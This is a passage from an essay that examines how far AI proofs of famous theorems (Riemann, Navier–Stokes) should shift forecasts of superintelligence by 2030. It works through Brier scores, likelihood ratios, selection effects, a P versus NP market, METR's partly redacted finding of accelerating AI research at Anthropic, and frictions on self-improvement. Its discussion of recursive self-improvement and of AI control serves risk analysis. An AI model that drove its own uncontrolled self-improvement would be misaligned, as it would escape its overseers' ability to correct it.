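Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This is a reason not to move every forecast earlier. The record supports earlier dates for mathematics, programming and other work that computers can check, but it is weaker evidence for an earlier date for AGI as LEAP defines it, which requires success in every desk job.

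### Forecasts that were too early

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, along with Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. By September 2026 the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and of those five only the one about Olympiad gold had come true.

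The ledger's hit rate of one in five is compatible with Todd's favourable view of company leaders, because the ledger counts only predictions that came true on time. Todd's rule of thumb allows for delay: what leaders say will happen in six months takes between six and 18. A leader whose predictions always came true a year late would score zero on the ledger but still be useful to anyone who added a year. The ledger also covers the most attention-getting predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

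Some older forecasts missed by far more than a year. I. J. Good, who first defined superintelligence, thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist before 2000. In 1970 a magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would exist by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes all three, but it collects only failures, so it can't be used to work out how often such forecasts fail.

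The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take 12 months took about 18. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data in July, they raised the figure to about 75%. But Lifland and colleagues calculated that in November the speed-up AI gives to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

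### Scoring 20% and 40%

The Brier score turns a forecast's accuracy into a number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

LEAP's median forecast of a Millennium Prize by 2030 was about 20%, while Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that his was 40%. If the question resolves yes, the median scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Mayland scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, where lower is better. Both do worse than an uninformed guess of 50%, which scores 0.25. If it resolves no, the median scores 0.04 and Mayland 0.16. Mayland's score is better by 0.28 in the first case and worse by 0.12 in the second, so his forecast has the better expected score if the true chance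 is above 30%.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Mayland believes the chance is 40%, stating 40% gives him an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Stating 20% to fit in with the panel would give him an expected score of 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28, which is worse.

Mayland also gave 2% for 2027 and 80% for 2040, while the median expert gave 10% and 60%. If we assume the answer for 2027 is no, three outcomes are possible.

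| Outcome for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Median expert's average score | Mayland's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No, yes, yes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| No, no, yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No, no, no | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The two sets of forecasts are quite different but tie in the second row. These three tests of skill are also not independent, because a yes in 2030 guarantees a yes in 2040. To tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, we would need scores on dozens of questions that don't depend on the same event.

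A score doesn't show whether a forecaster was right for good reasons either. The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Hassabis's remark about how close Google DeepMind was to a solution. If the Navier–Stokes proof resolves the 2030 question as yes, he will score well because of work by OpenAI, not Google DeepMind.

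## How far one result should move a forecast

The forecasts by LEAP and the AI Futures Project predate the Riemann proof, so anyone who uses them now has to decide how much the proof should change them. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the answer in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

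The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that ASI will exist by the end of 2030, and the evidence is an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Suppose two forecasters each gave ASI by 2030 a 20% chance before seeing the proof, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One thinks the proof was three times as likely in a world that will have ASI by 2030 as in one that won't. That raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The other thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, which raises the odds to 0.3 and the probability to about 23%. Both ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. Both forecasters accept that the proof is correct and started from the same probability, so their forecasts differ only because they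 chose different ratios.

A result is strong evidence for a forecast of ASI if it is much more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong, however surprising it is. If the proof had a 3% chance in the first case and a 1% chance in the second, the likelihood ratio is 3, just as it would be with 60% and 20%. If it had a 1% chance in both, it is surprising but shouldn't change the forecast. Expecting a result does limit how far it can raise a forecast. Someone who gave the proof an even chance beforehand can raise a 20% forecast to 40% at most.

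Forecasters rarely publish their ratios, but we can work them out when they say how a future result would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the pilot study from the previous section, surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. The superforecasters raised their probability of the acceleration from 8% to 18% on the assumption that AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects, which implies a ratio of about 2.5. The experts went from 20% to 20.5%, a ratio of 1.03. But they thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI can replace human researchers, which implies a ratio above 4. The samples are tiny and medians are a rough basis for ratios, but a ratio of 3 for a theorem looks high next to these.

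The noisier a measurement is, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1, and the less it should move a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from barely above the previous model's five hours to far above the December forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally but still concludes that her forecasts were much too conservative.

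### The case for a large ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligence could kill everyone. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he gives two reasons why the result should move forecasts a lot. People had named the Riemann hypothesis, over three decades, as the problem whose solution by AI would be a danger sign. He also expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI.

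Naming a problem in advance matters because it stops a company from picking its best result afterwards. Suppose a weak system has a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem and a strong one has a 10% chance. If the system solves a single problem named beforehand, the likelihood ratio in favour of a strong system is 10. If the company instead tries 200 problems and announces whatever it solves, the weak system has an 87% chance of at least one success and the strong one is almost certain to have one. The likelihood ratio for the news that "AI has solved a famous problem" is then only about 1.15.

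In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland named this danger sign when he said he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Häggström also remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as naming the Riemann hypothesis, but then found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. People had therefore proposed at least two danger signs, which weakens Yudkowsky's point a little.

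People can also agree on a danger sign and be wrong about what it means. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but the programs that later did so were not. So Yudkowsky needs his argument about methods, which gives a reason to expect success in mathematics to spread to other work.

Häggström similarly thinks that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and fears that AI systems could start a cycle of self-improvement within months. A sceptic can reply that a proof checker gives a nearly certain answer within hours or days, while testing a new training method may take an expensive run and often gives ambiguous results.

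Others have argued that the proof came early only because the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who is also known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, replied that finding "radically more efficient AI algos" might then be easier than expected too. He has a point, because people have been unreliable at judging how hard these problems are. But the ease of proving the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about how hard it is to find better AI algorithms, unless both are easy for the same reason.

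### The case for a small ratio

Mathematics may be a poor guide to the rest of science because proofs are so easy to check. An AI system can try a proof a million times, and a program will reject every failed attempt. But a biologist who wants to test a million ideas about cancer has to run a million experiments.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much slow experiments would hold back a very intelligent system. An agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the hypotheses is productive. Its chance of picking a productive one is

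π = β + (1 − β) × r

If a tenth of the pool is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent is 4.8 times faster. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1).

Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took 100. Having to get permission can slow work further. When some steps of digital work needed authorisation, a very intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8.

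The ceiling of 9 comes from numbers Luuk chose, not from measurements of people or machines. It would be 100 against an agent with β = 0.009. The agents also pick one hypothesis at a time, whereas a real laboratory can run hundreds of tests in parallel and a good scientist can design one experiment that replaces ten, although greater intelligence would not make cells divide faster.

Testing can also be slow outside the laboratory. Cotra and Narayanan's conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to learn from failures in the real world. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

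MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human research labour could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Progress could be this fast even with slow experiments if a huge number of artificial researchers can run many projects at once and learn more from existing data.

Slow experiments are a weak reason to doubt ASI by 2030, because AI research is mostly digital and Luuk concedes that purely digital work largely avoids this bottleneck. They are a much better reason to doubt that an ASI built in 2030 would have overturned biology by 2031.

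### Why five proofs are not five pieces of evidence

AI systems produced several famous results in the autumn of 2026. If five of them were independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, and a forecaster who started at 20% would move to 98%.

This is a mistake, because the ratio for each new proof depends on the earlier proofs. Once we know that AI has become very good at proofs, more proofs are likely whether ASI is near or not. If the first proof has a ratio of 3 and each of the next four has a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio is 4.4, which gives a probability of 52%.

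The results also share causes. A rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result by OpenAI. Results from two companies that learn from each other provide much less evidence than results from two that worked in isolation.

### One success in six attempts

Companies usually announce the problems their systems solve and leave out the rest. For Navier–Stokes, we know some of the other problems the model tried. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its model on all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. The model solved one of the six. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

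One success in six is 17%, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. Even that interval is valid only if the other five were fair trials, but OpenAI moved agents off them partway through. Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, which leaves at most 34 billion on average for each of the other five. OpenAI also tried some other important problems and a set of easier ones, but doesn't say how many.

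Evidence of what AI can't do also goes out of date. Less than three months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's proof of existence for Yang–Mills theory had settled part of another problem on the list. Anyone who thought in September that both were beyond AI's reach would have been badly wrong.

Selection can even affect which questions people ask. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%. The biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people seldom ask whether someone will solve a 167-year-old problem in the next 40 days unless they have heard something.

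### The P versus NP market

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the price of a real-money bet that someone would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. The odds rose from 1:19 to better than 1:1, so if the proof was the only news, traders gave it a likelihood ratio of at least 19.

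Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but also thinks the old price was too low and has no strong opinion on the new one for 2028. The short-term price, which implied a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days, looks harder to defend. A 50% chance spread evenly over the 402 days until 2028 would give the first 37 days only about 5%. The difference could reflect rumours of a finished proof, which could justify it, or just excitement.

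Traders could also consider AI proofs, released the same month, that VP and VNP differ, which settle an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. P versus NP itself was still open on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026). Even a correctly priced bet on one more theorem is a poor guide to how far a forecast of ASI should move.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measurements of AI research are more direct evidence about ASI than any theorem is. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding, that on well-specified tasks the company is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.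 METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The finding rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

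METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which fits the speed-up of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. If the new rate is only 1.4 times the old one, AI accounts for a speed-up of 1.3. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So the result is either very surprising or close to what a well-informed forecaster predicted, depending on which data we use.

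Readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR can give its conclusions some extra weight, but they shouldn't assume the redacted evidence is conclusive.

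Anthropic's August report shows how much a public version can leave out. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

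News reports left out an important limit, which is that the finding applies to "well-specified tasks". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but its summary doesn't mention that limit. Well-specified tasks mostly have clear answers, so the assessment shares a weakness with the mathematical proofs.

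The amount of code AI writes is even weaker evidence of faster research. In a July note on researchers' productivity, METR (2026) points out that AI may write longer code for the same job, that much of it may be low-value code nobody would have bothered to write before, and that researchers may produce some of it for fun.

A forecaster who has already updated on METR's assessment should use a much smaller ratio for the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky and Häggström reason from mathematical ability to AI research, and from there to superintelligence, but METR tried to measure AI's effect on research directly, at the company whose model helped prove the theorem.

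### What could slow the acceleration

If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, writes Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth that feeds on itself can be very fast. If one doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real system can do this, so something has to slow it down. Genewein and colleagues discuss several possible frictions:

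- **Money.** They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If spending stopped growing, the total would be 4.5, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of three.
- **Diminishing returns.** If every equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in computing brings only steady progress.
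- **Data.** Developers may run out of good training data, although AI systems can generate more in simulations and by acting in the real world.
- **Running costs.** More capable systems may need far more computing power to run, and research has to compete with customers for it.
- **Human work.** Any tasks that AI still can't do would hold up the rest.

Genewein and colleagues don't know when these frictions will start to matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck over roughly the next year, but a forecast for the end of 2030 has to cover four years. Anthropic, which is well placed to know, writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up its work, but that a system able to design its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

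### Observations that should move a forecast, strongest first

The ratios below are illustrative. They apply to the claim that ASI will exist by the end of 2030, and they assume each observation comes by the end of 2027. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and 1/4 is stronger evidence against it than 3 is for it.

1. **Independent auditors find AI research running at four times its old pace at several companies, and publish the evidence (ratio 5, from 20% to 56%).** Most routes to ASI by 2030 depend on such an acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* stated in advance that a real fourfold gain in productivity would radically shorten its author's timelines, and suggested that a third party survey or interview the staff.
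2. **The speed-up falls back to 1.2 or less while computing power keeps growing (ratio 1/4, from 20% to 6%).** This would suggest that the frictions already matter, or that 2026 was a single jump.
3. **An AI system finds an explanation that biologists had sought for years, and other laboratories confirm it (ratio 3, from 20% to 43%).** Success where checking is slow would answer the main objection to generalising from mathematics.
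4. **The best score on the Remote Labor Index stays near 41% (ratio 1/2.5, from 20% to 9%).** An ASI has to do nearly all cognitive work, and ordinary freelance projects are a modest part of it.
5. **A system solves half the problems on a list that covers many sciences, with the list fixed in advance and every attempt published (ratio 2, from 20% to 33%).** The published failures would rule out most selection effects.
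6. **AI proves another famous theorem, even that P and NP differ (ratio 1.1, from 20% to 22%).** We already know that AI is very good at proofs. A practical fast algorithm showing that P equals NP would deserve a much larger ratio, because it could speed up searches of almost every kind, but most computer scientists expect the opposite answer.
7. **The head of an AI company announces that superintelligence has arrived (ratio about 1, no change).** Company leaders have reasons to say this whether or not it is true.
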